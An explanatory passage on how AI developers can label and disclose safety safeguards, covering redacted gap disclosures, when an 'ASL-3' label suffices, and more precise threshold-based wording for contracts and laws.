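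The more serious drawback is that a public note that classifiers do not run on a particular access route would help anyone planning to misuse it. The developer could give the full form to a regulator or auditor and publish a version that reads "one gap withheld for security reasons". Anthropic does something similar with its Risk Reports. It discloses each redaction in the public version and aims to give a brief reason, and at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. When an outside organisation does a full review under the policy, it also assesses whether the redactions are justified.

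A single label is enough when the reader only needs to know which safeguards apply, the label covers both deployment and security, and every user of the product gets the same protection. Staff who work under one version of a policy can call something "ASL-3" without much risk of confusion. A company can use the label in an announcement if the announcement links to the form.

Contracts and laws need the longer wording because someone may have to enforce them. A promise of "hardened security for every ASL-3 model" leaves unclear whether it covers a model given ASL-3 protections only as a precaution. A drafter could instead require hardened security "for every model that the developer has not shown to be below the CBRN-3 threshold" and attach the definition of that threshold. The duty then applies to a model like Opus 4 whether or not anyone calls it an ASL-3 model.

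A journalist rarely has room for eight fields but can make the main distinction in one sentence: "Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help amateurs make biological weapons, so it released the model with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards."
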